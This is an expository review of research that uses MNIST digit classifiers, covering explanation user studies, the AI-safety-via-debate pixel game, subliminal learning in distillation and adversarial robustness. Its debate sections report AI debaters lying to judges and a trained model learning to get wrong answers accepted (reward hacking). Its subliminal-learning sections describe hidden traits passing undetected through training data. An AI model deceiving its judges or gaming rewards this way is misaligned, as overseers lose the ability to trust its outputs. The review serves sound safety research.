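People rated the examples most helpful for right answers on MNIST, where they needed them least. Ford and Keane suspect that people call an explanation helpful when the task is easy.

They also conclude that examples help people confirm right answers in an unfamiliar script but don't help them find mistakes. The experiment can't support either claim, because every participant saw examples. It shows that results from digits may not carry over to people who can't check the answer themselves. On MNIST, ratings of wrong answers start near the bottom of the scale, so an explanation can't lower them much. On Kannada, the ratings are near the middle because people are unsure, and an explanation could raise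 or lower them. A study that finds no harm on familiar digits may therefore miss harm to the people who most need explanations. Adding an unfamiliar script to check for this takes little extra work, since the same participants can do both.

### Typical examples instead of similar ones

Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, tried to make the examples more useful for Kannada. Their program takes the median of every pixel over all training images of a digit, which gives a typical image P. It also finds up to seven regions that matter to the network for that digit. It then scores each training image x of the digit by

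L = Σₘ Σᵢ Mₘᵢ(xᵢ − Pᵢ)²,

where Mₘᵢ is 1 if pixel i lies in region m and 0 otherwise. The three images with the lowest scores become the explanation.

Ninety-eight people judged 36 Kannada digits, half of which the network had got wrong. About half the participants saw typical examples, and the rest saw nearest neighbours from a twin system.

| | Typical examples | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
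| Rating of wrong answers | 2.49 | 2.83 |
| Rating of right answers | 4.33 | 4.35 |
| Answers judged correctly | 70% | 65% |
| Seconds per digit | 12.9 | 15.7 |

Typical examples helped people find mistakes and work faster, without making them doubt correct answers. But people did not rate these examples as more helpful, and their trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly from the other group's.

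The formula doesn't use the drawing. If the program ranks every training image of the digit, as Ford and Keane describe, it shows the same three examples whenever the network gives that answer. The examples then teach people what the digit normally looks like, so they can see when a drawing doesn't fit. This is useful, but people learn almost nothing about how the network classified this particular drawing. A plain chart of the ten digits might help them just as much, and would make a good control.

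### Reading and repairing mistakes

People can also help test a network without seeing any explanation. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, altered digits until a CNN gave a chosen wrong answer, then asked 11 people what the results looked like. People read 2% of the altered digits as the chosen digit when the network was an ordinary one, and 16% when it had been trained with a penalty on its gradients at all pixels. The second network's mistakes were also more often "reasonable" (42% against 26%), though that category includes images that people found unreadable. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and Ross and Doshi-Velez call the study a pilot.

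In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) had people create counterfactual explanations, which show how an input would have to change for the network to give a different answer. Forty-two computer science students each edited 50 misclassified digits with an on-screen pen and eraser. For example, they might be told that the program had labelled a 5 as a 3 and asked to change the image to help the program. Half were told to make the smallest changes they could.

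Many algorithms for this task look for the smallest change that works. The students changed the digits much more than three of the four tested algorithms did, even when told to change as little as possible, and their digits looked more typical. On a measure of the network's confidence, where 1 is the maximum, the students' versions scored 0.94 and the algorithms' versions scored between 0.33 and 0.66.

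Delaney and colleagues averaged all the students' versions of each digit before the comparison. Averaging can only reduce the measured size of the edits, so it can't explain why they were large. But it also tends to produce a typical-looking digit, which may account for part of the other results. The students also had good reason to make large edits, because they were trying to help the program and apparently did not see whether its answer had changed. They might prefer smaller changes in an explanation written for them.

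### Which mistakes to show, and how many

A good network gets about 1% of digits wrong, so a participant who judged 100 random digits would see about one mistake. Researchers therefore show far more mistakes than the network makes. The network in *Play MNIST For Me!* was about 99% accurate, and Ford, Kenny and Keane had to collect errors over several runs to reach a 60% error rate in what they showed participants. Ford and Keane (2022) used networks with an error rate of about 4%, but 43% of the items they showed were errors. In *Advancing Post Hoc Case Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (2023), which used photographs of everyday things, each person saw 24 mistakes and eight right answers.

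Trust ratings are hard to use when 60% of the classifications participants see are wrong. Those participants are judging a much worse classifier than the real one, so their distrust is weak evidence of how they would feel about a network that fails once in 100 digits.

The share of wrong answers shown to participants can even change which explanation scores higher. In the bird study, about half of the answers were wrong, and people who saw several species judged 65% of them correctly, compared with 55% for those who saw one. The classifier is normally right 88.6% of the time. If people accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones at the same rates on an ordinary sample of birds, those who saw one species would score about 83% and those who saw several about 76%. Accepting every answer would score 89%. People might behave differently when mistakes are rare, and catching one may matter more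 than accepting several right answers. Studies should therefore report the two rates separately, as Nguyen and colleagues do, so that readers can calculate the result for their own case.

The choice of mistakes matters as much as their number. A network that is 99% accurate fails mostly on oddly written digits, and some of the answers marked wrong are right. Northcutt and colleagues found ten MNIST test images for which most workers preferred a network's answer to the official label. The CNN that Delaney and colleagues used made 107 mistakes on the test set, so up to about a tenth of them could be such cases. A participant who accepts one of these answers is right but is counted as having missed an error. To avoid this, people other than the participants should first read the digits without seeing any labels.

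A study also needs enough images and participants. Delaney and colleagues criticise an earlier comparison of ten conditions in which only two experts tried the winning method, on five images each. Such a result may depend entirely on which five images the researchers picked.

### What to measure, and against what

As with teaching tools, people's opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to what it does for them. In the 2025 Kannada experiment, people found more mistakes when shown typical examples but didn't rate those examples as more helpful. People can also overrate explanations. In *Comprehension is a double-edged sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) found that people were more likely to draw unsupported conclusions from explanations that were easy to understand. Suh and colleagues complain that many studies just ask whether something is explainable, or compare it with an obviously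 worse explanation.

Having people find the network's mistakes is a better measure of an explanation, but on MNIST most people can find them without one. A harder test is to have people predict what the network will do. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,150 people studied a few of a classifier's answers and then predicted its answers to new images. With digits, participants could try to pick out the drawings that the network will misread, which takes more than knowing how to read digits.

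Extra pictures may also affect people regardless of their content, by making the task more interesting or the program look more thorough. A control group should therefore see a display of the same size with no useful information. *The Drawback of Insight* (2024) describes an experiment that gave each of 225 people no explanation, a "placebic" one or a meaningful one. The experiment in *Sparks of Explainability* also had three groups, and its control maps marked parts of the image without regard to the classifier. People who saw these maps predicted the classifier's answers less well than people who saw no maps.

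An uninformative display can thus do harm, which makes the result from *Play MNIST For Me!* harder to interpret. The control group saw three unrelated digits. The difference of 0.20 may have arisen because the similar digits made wrong answers look better, or because the unrelated digits made them look worse. A third group with no extra images would show which it was.

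## Trying out AI safety ideas on a digit classifier

In most experiments that test explanations on digits, people can check the network's answers. AI safety research, by contrast, often deals with AI systems that know or can do more than their supervisors. Ideas for that situation are hard to test directly because nobody has reliable answers to score the results against. A digit classifier allows a small-scale test because researchers can hide most of an image from a judge, or keep all digits out of a network's training data, and still know the correct label of every image.

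Researchers can also read or change any weight in a network this small, and it trains in minutes, so they can run an experiment 100 times instead of three. Casper's challenge relied on the same advantages, since Casper had chosen the rule that entrants had to find.

### The debate game

Developers often train AI systems by having people rate their answers. This fails when people can't tell a good answer from a bad one. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge. Both systems answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner. Only the winner gets a reward, so each system gains by exposing flaws in the other's case.

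The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. This holds for counting primes. Suppose Alice gives a wrong figure for the number of primes below a billion. The judge can't count them all, but Alice must also give figures for the lower and upper halves of the range, and at least one of these must be wrong too. Bob identifies a wrong one, Alice splits that half in the same way, and after about 30 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test.

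Irving and colleagues use such arguments to prove that, with perfect play, debate lets a judge limited to quick checks decide any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Without an opponent to point out flaws, the same judge can decide only questions in NP, where a correct answer comes with evidence that is quick to verify. The proof assumes perfect players and a judge who makes no mistakes, so Irving and colleagues treat it as an analogy and call for experiments.

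### Debating with four or six pixels

Language models were too weak for useful debates in 2018, so Irving and colleagues replaced the arguments with pixels. Their judge is a small CNN trained to classify a digit from a few randomly chosen pixels containing ink. Its input is two grids, one marking which pixels are visible and the other giving their values. The judge classifies 48.2% of the test digits correctly from four random pixels and 59.4% from six. Its weights stay fixed during the debates.

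Both players see the whole image. One argues for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They name their digits at the start, then take turns revealing one inked pixel at a time until the judge has four or six. The player whose digit gets the higher logit wins, and the other eight logits don't count. Neither player can misreport a pixel, but the liar can choose misleading ones. If the image shows a 4 and the liar claims it is a 9, the liar might reveal ink along the stem, which both digits have. The honest player might reveal the end of the crossbar where it sticks out past the stem, because a 9 rarely has ink there.

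Both players choose pixels by Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs, rather than with a trained network. Before each move, the program tries out 10,000 ways the game could continue and runs the judge on the result of each. For every image, Irving and colleagues played separate games for each of the nine possible lies, and the liar won the image if any lie succeeded. They averaged the results of three games per lie to reduce the effect of luck in the search.

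| Pixels revealed | Random pixels | Debate, liar can change digit | Debate, liar names a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Debate thus raised accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2% with four pixels and from 59.4% to 88.9% with six. The judge chooses among ten digits on its own and between only two in a debate, but the comparison is still fair because the honest player has to beat all nine lies. If the same pixels appeared in all nine games, the honest player would win them all only when the correct digit had the highest of the ten logits, which is also the condition for a correct answer without debate. Debate improves accuracy because the honest player can respond to each lie with different pixels.

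This advantage shrinks if the liar doesn't have to name a digit. The judge then picks the highest of all ten logits, and any wrong answer counts as a win for the liar, who can switch between false digits during the game. With four pixels, the honest player won only 51.0% of these games when moving first and 68.4% when moving second. The second player has the last move, so it can respond to every pixel the other has revealed.

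Most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule that players may reveal only inked pixels, which prevents an honest player from refuting an 8 by revealing blank paper where an 8 would have ink. In Bach and colleagues' attribution maps of a 4, the gap at the top likewise counted as evidence against a 9.

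### From pixels to arguments

The judge can rely on a pixel, but a statement in a spoken debate may be false or impossible to check. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) identifies this as one of two issues that the digit experiment leaves open. The other is whether people can judge a debate accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception. The digit judge also has no opinion about an image before the debate starts, whereas people often favour arguments for what they already believe, which Irving and colleagues discuss as a reason debate might fail.

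The experiment also doesn't show that training would produce honest players, because Irving and colleagues assigned the roles and used search instead of training. The players' only advantage over the judge is access to the whole image. A system that reasons better than its judge might have to explain something the judge can't follow, which never happens with pixels.

Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could play a similar game with photographs. Two players argue over whether a hidden picture shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel. An honest player might say that a certain point is the cat's green eye. A liar who calls it a blade of grass then has to explain why there is no green above or below it. The honest player usually won, but the games were informal, and Irving and colleagues left proper trials to later work.

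*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier debate experiments with language models, which had mixed results. Debate helped when the debaters could draw on a text that the judge couldn't read, but did not consistently help when the judge had the same information as the debaters. The digit game hides the image from the judge, so it tests debate under favourable conditions.

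Some evidence supports the claim that lying is harder. According to *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), language models were most persuasive when they defended positions they already held, although arguing for the opposite side could produce more elaborate arguments. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems, with one model as judge and a stronger one both proposing and criticising solutions. Criticism improved the judge's verdicts in three pairs. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarising it. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable.

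Carro and colleagues asked people to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological topic, then to choose again after reading a debate between two AI systems. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after the debate, but did not improve when a single AI system argued for one answer. The gain is encouraging, though 58% is still not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. Debate helped language models less reliably when they were the judges. It raised one model's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while another's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that chance could explain.

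In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate while training a language model to solve mathematics problems. The model earned a reward when a weaker model, acting as judge, accepted its answer. Without a critic, it learned to get wrong answers accepted. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic. This worked only after the researchers limited the critic to 150 words. In early runs without the limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length. This weakness of the judge has no counterpart in a game with a fixed number of pixels.

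### Learning to read digits from noise

Handwritten digits have also helped researchers study a risk in distillation, a common practice in which one model, the student, learns to copy the outputs of another, the teacher. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can acquire traits that don't appear in the copied outputs, an effect they called subliminal learning. They had a language model that preferred owls write lists of numbers, then trained another copy of the model on the lists. The second copy came to prefer owls too. If harmful traits can spread in the same way, checking the training data for harmful content won't stop them.

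Cloud and colleagues found a similar effect in an MLP trained on MNIST. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated that experiment with 100 different sets of starting weights. The network has 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 256 units and 13 outputs, for a total of 270,093 weights and biases. Ten outputs are the usual digit logits, and the other three have no assigned meaning.

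The teacher and the student start with identical random weights. The teacher makes five passes over 50,000 digits, with a loss that uses only the ten digit logits. The student makes five passes over 60,000 images of random noise, with a loss that compares only its three extra outputs with the teacher's. It never trains on digits, labels or the teacher's digit logits. Across runs, the student classified an average of 55.3% of the test digits correctly, with a range of 26% to 76%, compared with about 10% by chance. Cloud and colleagues' student also passed 50%.

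The information reaches the student through the hidden layers. The teacher's loss excludes the three extra outputs, so their weights keep their random starting values. But these outputs are weighted sums of the last hidden layer's activations, so they change as the teacher's hidden layers adapt to digits. To match them, the student has to change its own hidden layers. The student's loss excludes the digit logits, so the weights that produce them also keep their random starting values. The student therefore classifies digits using untrained output weights and hidden layers trained only on noise.

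In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) ran several controls on a smaller network with one hidden layer and 20 extra outputs.

| Student | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same starting weights as the teacher | 75.2% |
| Different starting weights | 9.5% |
| No training | 8.4% |
| Training changes only the extra outputs' weights | 8.4% |
| Training changes only the hidden layer | 73.1% |

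A student with different starting weights learned nothing about digits. Training only the extra outputs' weights gave exactly the same accuracy as no training, because those weights don't affect the digit logits. Training only the hidden layer gave nearly the full effect.

However, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) found on MNIST that the student can learn without closely matched starting weights, as long as the output weights are compatible. This makes sense because if the student's output weights combine the hidden units differently from the teacher's, training it to match three sums does little to make its hidden layers resemble the teacher's.

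### Why the first step helps

Cloud and colleagues proved that if the teacher and student start with the same weights, the student's first small step can't point away from the change that training made to the teacher's weights. Zhang and Chen (2026) give a short version of the argument in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*. If training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ, the teacher's extra outputs differ from the untrained student's by about JΔ, where J contains the derivatives of those outputs with respect to the weights.

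Suppose the student reduces the squared difference ½‖h(θ) − h(θ₀ + Δ)‖², where h stands for the extra outputs on the noise images. A gradient step of size ε changes its weights by

δ = ε JᵀJΔ.

The inner product of the student's change and the teacher's is then

Δ · δ = ε ΔᵀJᵀJΔ = ε‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

A sum of squares can't be negative, and the result is zero only if the teacher's change had no effect on the extra outputs for these images. Kitkana and Arora used a loss that compares probabilities instead, but the same argument works.

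The result guarantees that the student's step agrees with the teacher's change overall, but individual weights can still move in opposite directions. Suppose a network has two weights and one extra output, with J = (1, 2), and the teacher's weights changed by Δ = (3, −1). The extra output changed by 3 − 2 = 1, so the student's step is ε(1, 2). The student's second weight moves in the opposite direction to the teacher's, but the inner product of the student's step and the teacher's change is ε(3 − 2) = ε, which is positive.

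This agreement also improves digit classification if the teacher took a single small step to reduce the digit loss L. In that case Δ = −η∇L, where η is the teacher's step size, and the student's step changes the digit loss by about

∇L · δ = −(1/η) Δ · δ ≤ 0.

The student's digit loss therefore falls or stays the same, although its step used no digits. The argument fails if the two networks start with different weights, because the gap between their outputs is then no longer JΔ and mostly reflects their unrelated random weights.

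### What happens over many steps

In the digit experiment, the student takes about 300 steps, and the proof covers only the first. After that, the student has different weights and therefore different derivatives. The teacher also takes many steps, so its total change may be too large for the approximation. Zhang and Chen found that students of a similar MLP became more accurate as the teacher's change grew, up to a point, and then less accurate.

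Kitkana and Arora tested whether the agreement lasts. At each step, they compared the gradient of the student's copying loss with the gradient of its digit loss, calculated on 10,000 digits held out from training. The inner product was positive on 78% of steps. The agreement was very weak, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075. Two random directions in 270,093 dimensions would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.002, positive or negative. The agreement was strongest early in training, when the student's digit loss fell fastest.

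To test whether this slight agreement causes the learning, they removed it. If g is the copying gradient and t the digit gradient, they replaced g by

g′ = g − (g · t / ‖t‖²) t

whenever g · t was positive, and left it unchanged otherwise. The students still matched the teacher's extra outputs just as well, but their accuracy on digits fell from 55.3% to 10.1%. This is good evidence that the agreement matters. It may exaggerate how much, because the procedure removed the part of each step that helped with digits but kept any part that harmed it. The digit loss did in fact rise markedly. Removing both parts would have been a cleaner test.

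The procedure isn't a practical defence, because it requires labelled examples of the trait a developer wants to block. Kitkana and Arora also tested liminal training, a defence that needs no such examples. It adds a penalty that keeps the student's outputs close to those of the starting network, then gradually removes the penalty. This weakened the agreement and slowed the students' learning early on, but they caught up as the penalty faded and still reached 49.0%.

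### The kernel account

Li and colleagues look at the effect on the digit logits instead of the weights. For a teacher and student that each take one step, the change in the student's logits for a digit image is about

Δz ≈ −c MMᵀ∇ℓ, where M = W₁KW₂ᵀ.

Here c is the product of the two step sizes, and ∇ℓ is the gradient of the digit loss with respect to the logits. W₁ and W₂ are the output weights for the digit logits and the extra outputs. The kernel matrix K measures how strongly a step taken for a noise image affects the hidden activations for the digit image. A matrix of the form MMᵀ can weaken or distort a change in the logits, but it can't turn a change that lowers the loss into one that raises it.

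The formula also predicts that the number of extra outputs limits what the student can learn, since the rank of M can't exceed that number. In Li and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rose sharply as they added extra outputs and levelled off between five and ten, with a maximum of about 83%. In the forum notes *zroe1's shortform*, zroe1 examined the weights between the two hidden layers and found about as many prominent new directions as extra outputs.

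The choice of images matters too, because K has to be large enough for a step on one image to affect the other. Random noise worked better than real digits, digits with shuffled pixels worked worse than both, and constant images hardly worked at all. Li and colleagues attribute this to noise activating a wider range of hidden features. This is plausible, but it is not obvious why a step on one real digit should affect other digits less than a step on noise does.

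For longer training, their formula has extra terms that come from changes in the kernel and from the teacher's other training images. Li and colleagues argue that these terms act as noise and cancel out over many steps, while the helpful term accumulates. This would explain the weak but persistent agreement that Kitkana and Arora found, but Li and colleagues assume the cancellation rather than prove it.

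The extra outputs also carry hidden information unusually well. Zhang and Chen tested whether a network's normal outputs can carry it too. They trained a network on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST together, then retrained a copy, the teacher, to confuse trousers with sandals. They then trained a student, starting from the original network's weights, to match only the teacher's digit logits on real digits. In CNNs, almost none of the confusion reached the student. In an MLP with only four hidden units, the student confused the two about 41% as often as the teacher did, and wider MLPs passed on less. Simulated quantum networks, the paper's main subject, passed on about 95% of the confusion. So hidden traits don't always spread easily when one network copies another's normal outputs, despite the strong effect in the standard digit experiment.

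### Why language models are different

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler explanation for language models. A steering vector is a fixed set of values that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. An instruction such as "You love cats" affects the teacher much as adding such a vector would, and the student learns a similar vector from the lists of numbers the teacher writes. When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the lists, the student acquired almost none of the preference. Undoing the corresponding change in a trained student removed more than half of the preference.

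They then tested this explanation on the digit network. A unit's bias adds the same amount for every image, so it is the closest equivalent to a steering vector. They froze all the student's weights and trained only its biases. Its accuracy stayed near 10%, although training the whole network worked as usual. This is probably because a preference for cats pushes every answer about animals in the same direction, while reading digits requires a different response to each image.

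The two kinds of model also respond differently to the training method. Researchers often adapt language models with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to each weight matrix. The rank of the addition limits how complex the change can be. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that traits spread best at intermediate ranks. In one case, a student named wolves as its favourite animal in 50% of answers at rank 32, compared with 22% at rank 256 and 9% before training. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, which is how the digit student normally learns. It also mostly disappeared when they tested the model with a different system prompt from the one used in training.

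| | Digit network | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Student unrelated to the teacher | No transfer | No transfer |
| Training all the weights | Works | Effect disappears |
| Plain gradient descent | Works, even with one step | Fails in Blank and colleagues' tests |
| Learning a constant shift | Not enough | Explains most of the effect |

The result for plain gradient descent is disputed. Blank and colleagues cite another study in which it worked on language models after careful tuning, but they could not reproduce that finding.

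The digit network is therefore a good stand-in for a language model on only some questions. It shows that subliminal learning doesn't depend on language, and it let researchers follow the one-step argument through hundreds of steps and repeat the experiment 100 times. But the same outward effect can have different causes in different models, which Blank and colleagues could discover only by testing both the digit network and a language model. An explanation that fits the digit network may therefore be wrong for a language model.

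Judging defences on digits alone is even riskier. Kitkana and Arora cite earlier work in which liminal training suppressed the effect in small language models, yet it barely helped on digits. A researcher who tried it only on the digit network would have rejected a method that may be useful. A researcher could just as easily accept a defence that blocks the route in the digit network but might leave a steering vector untouched.

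Some predictions from the digit network also hold in language models. Li and colleagues expected varied, meaningless inputs to transfer traits better there, as noise does in the digit network. They trained student models on a cat-preferring teacher's responses to different kinds of prompt. The students chose cats in 91% of answers after training on random numbers, 63% after random gibberish and 34% after medical questions, compared with about 3% without the teacher's influence.

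## Deciding whether a finding holds beyond digits, and choosing other data

Researchers had to run experiments on both digits and language models to learn how far subliminal learning is similar in the two, which takes up the time that small experiments should save. They can often guess sooner whether a finding will hold beyond digits, because MNIST has a few easily measured properties that most data lacks. A finding that depends on one of these properties will probably fail on data without it.

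### What makes the digits easy

Simple models do well on MNIST. A linear classifier gets about 92% of the test digits right. Classifiers can also learn much of the task from a few examples. Nielsen reports that several reached nearly 70% accuracy after training on five images of each digit, and nearly 75% with ten.

Hajnal (2026), in *On Linear Separability of the MNIST Handwritten Digits Dataset*, tested which digits a linear classifier can tell apart without any mistakes. For two digits, let yᵢ be 1 for images of one and −1 for images of the other. The digits are separable if some weights w and bias b satisfy

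yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every image i.

A solver either finds such weights or proves that none exist, in less than 25 seconds per pair. In the training set, 38 of the 45 pairs are separable. The exceptions are 4 and 9, 7 and 9, and every pair among 2, 3, 5 and 8 except 2 and 5. Adding the test images does not change the list. But no digit is separable from all nine others at once, which helps explain why a linear classifier gets 8% wrong. Training may also produce weights that separate the training images but not new ones. All 45 pairs are separable on the test set alone, but this is weaker evidence that the digits are separable, because the classifier has 784 weights to fit only about 2,000 images per pair.

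A single pixel is sometimes enough to tell two MNIST digits apart. *Comparing pairs of MNIST digits based on one pixel* (2017), a script by David Robinson, posting as dgrtwo, scores every pixel by how well its darkness separates two digits, but covers only the digits 0 to 4. *Distinguishing pairs of classes on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with just one pixel* (2021) extends the idea to all 45 pairs. For each pair, it fits a classifier to every pixel in turn, keeps the one with the best training accuracy and scores it on held-out images. The best pixel tells 0 from 1 with 99% accuracy and 3 from 5 with 76%. Accuracy reaches 90% for 15 of the pairs.

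Fashion-MNIST cites Robinson's analysis as evidence that MNIST is too easy. Yet a single pixel separates 33 pairs of Fashion-MNIST classes with at least 90% accuracy, more than twice as many as in MNIST. One well-placed pixel can separate trousers from sneakers because their outlines are so different, but coats and shirts are hard to tell apart this way (67% accuracy). One-pixel accuracy on pairs is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to choose among ten classes.

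MNIST pixels are also nearly black or white, with grey mainly at the edges of strokes. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) trained one CNN on the usual images and another on images with every pixel rounded to 0 or 1. Rounding lowered test accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.5%.

Finally, each digit sits in the middle of an empty background. Its 20 by 20 box covers only 51% of the frame, and an average digit has enough ink to fill about 13%. Networks come to depend on this layout, which is why Mu and Gilmer's CNN failed so often on shifted digits. Training on harder images doesn't always solve the problem. In *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (2017), networks of one type classified 95.7% of ordinary digits correctly, 71% of rotated digits and 70% of digits with pictures behind them. Some of the drop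 probably occurred because those networks rounded every pixel first, which can merge a digit with its background, and because the two harder datasets normally have only 12,000 training images.

### Robust networks that threshold the pixels

A striking result on digits turned out to depend on the nearly black and white pixels. It concerns adversarial examples, images with small changes chosen to cause a mistake. Small changes can have a large effect because they add up. If an attacker may change each pixel by up to ε, the score of a linear classifier can move by as much as

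ε Σ |wᵢ|.

With 784 weights of size 0.05 and ε = 0.3, that is almost 12, enough to overturn most answers.

Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained networks on the worst changes they could find. They chose the weights θ to minimise

average over images of max L(θ, x + δ, y), with |δᵢ| ≤ 0.3 for every pixel,

where L is the loss, y the correct label and δ the change to the image. Nobody can calculate the maximum exactly, so they approximated it. The program starts from a random change, then moves each pixel by 0.01 in the direction that raises the loss, 40 times, and cuts off anything beyond 0.3. The network then trains on the altered image.

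An ordinary CNN's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under an attack with a single large step. The adversarially trained CNN was 98.8% accurate on unaltered digits and 89.3% accurate under the strongest attack that Madry and colleagues tried.

They then looked at the weights. The robust network used only three of the 32 filters in its first layer, and each of the three had just one weight that wasn't zero. Such a filter doesn't compare neighbouring pixels at all. It calculates

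max(0, αx − β)

for each pixel x, which is a threshold. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, for example, a blank pixel gives 0, and so does a blank pixel that an attacker has raised to 0.3. The attack on the blank background never reaches the second layer. Training found this trick without any hint from the researchers.

Rounding each pixel to black or white is a defense that suits digits and little else. If the cutoff is 0.5, an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.3 can flip only those between 0.2 and 0.8, which in MNIST are mostly at the edges of strokes. If brightness were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the attacker could flip 60% of the pixels. Rounding a photograph would also discard much of the shading that a classifier needs.

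On CIFAR-10, the same adversarial training helped less, even though the attacker could change each value by only 8 out of 255, about a tenth as much as on digits. It raised accuracy under attack from 3.5% to 45.8% but lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 95.2% to 87.3%. Adversarial training therefore made networks more robust on photographs too, but without the near-perfect protection and almost unchanged accuracy seen on digits.

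Schott and colleagues tested how much of the digit result came from thresholding by including a CNN that rounded its input pixels but had no adversarial training. They attacked this CNN, the network of Madry and colleagues and several others under three limits on how much an image could change. The first lets each pixel change by at most 0.3. The second limits the square root of the summed squared changes to 1.5, enough to turn two pixels from blank to black or to change all 784 by about 0.05. The third allows any change to at most 12 pixels. The table gives accuracy after the best attack found for each image.

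| Network | Unaltered | Each pixel by 0.3 | Total change 1.5 | Any 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CNN | 99.1% | 0% | 8% | 19% |
| CNN with rounded pixels | 98.5% | 64% | 3% | 38% |
| Adversarially trained CNN | 98.8% | 88% | 35% | 0% |
| Generative models | 99.0% | 8% | 80% | 78% |
| Generative models with rounded pixels | 99.0% | 77% | 39% | 82% |

Rounding alone raised accuracy from 0% to 64% under the first limit. Schott and colleagues conclude that adversarial training does "not much better" than rounding. The typical change needed to fool the network was indeed 0.34 for both, but at a limit of 0.3 the adversarially trained network was more accurate by 24 points. Thresholding therefore explains much of its robustness, but probably not all of it. Madry and colleagues had also tried building in thresholds and the network's other tricks by hand, but an attack fooled the resulting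 networks on every test image. They give few details, so it is hard to say why simple rounding worked better.

The last column shows the weakness of thresholds. A pixel that goes from blank to black crosses any threshold, and an attacker needed only four such pixels to fool the adversarially trained network on a typical digit, compared with nine for an ordinary CNN.

The choice of attack mattered as much as the limit. Madry and colleagues had reported good accuracy even for total changes of 4.5. Their attack followed the gradient, but below a threshold the gradient is zero, which gives the attack no direction to follow. Schott and colleagues added an attack that uses only the network's answers, and it made the network misclassify half the digits with total changes of 1.4 or less.

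Later work supports the main observation but complicates the explanation. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) also found that all but three of the first-layer filters were close to zero, and that the network did worse than an undefended one under some attacks. *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019) reports that rounding and adversarial training gave similar robustness on MNIST, but rounding took less training time. However, *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) found no consistent relation between the number of thresholding filters and how well a network did, among networks trained against several kinds of attack at once. Counting such filters is therefore not a reliable test of whether a network's robustness is real.

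Schott and colleagues' alternative has the same problem. They trained a separate generative model for each digit, then classified an image by which model best accounted for it. This gave the most balanced results in the table, but in a preliminary test on CIFAR-10 it classified only 54% of unaltered photographs correctly.

### Arguments about small datasets

In April 2017, Ian Goodfellow, a leading deep learning researcher, wrote on Twitter that people should move away from MNIST. François Chollet, who created Keras, argued there that many good ideas don't work well on MNIST and many bad ones do, so a result on digits is weak evidence about modern computer vision.

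Results on MNIST can hide a technique's value or exaggerate it. A technique that makes very deep networks trainable may show little benefit on MNIST, because a network with one hidden layer almost solves the task. Thresholding pixel values can look like a strong defence against adversarial examples on MNIST but a weaker one on photographs.

Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017), in *Fashion-MNIST*, noted that MNIST was still the most popular test dataset by Google searches despite such calls. They attributed this to its small size and to the libraries that load it automatically, so they built a harder dataset in the same format. To switch to it, a user only has to change the download address. They also ran the same classifiers on both datasets.

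| Classifier | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 87.3% | 79.8% |
| Support vector machine, linear | 92.9% | 83.9% |
| MLP, 100 hidden units | 97% | 87.1% |
| Support vector machine, curved boundary | 97.3% | 89.7% |

Every classifier does worse on Fashion-MNIST's clothing than on MNIST's digits, which leaves more room for improvement, but the gaps between classifiers hardly grow. Moving from a linear to a curved boundary adds 4.4 points on digits and 5.8 on clothing. The uncertainty of each score also grows, from about 0.3 points either way at 97.3% to 0.6 at 89.7%. Fashion-MNIST is therefore harder than MNIST, but not much better at distinguishing between these methods.

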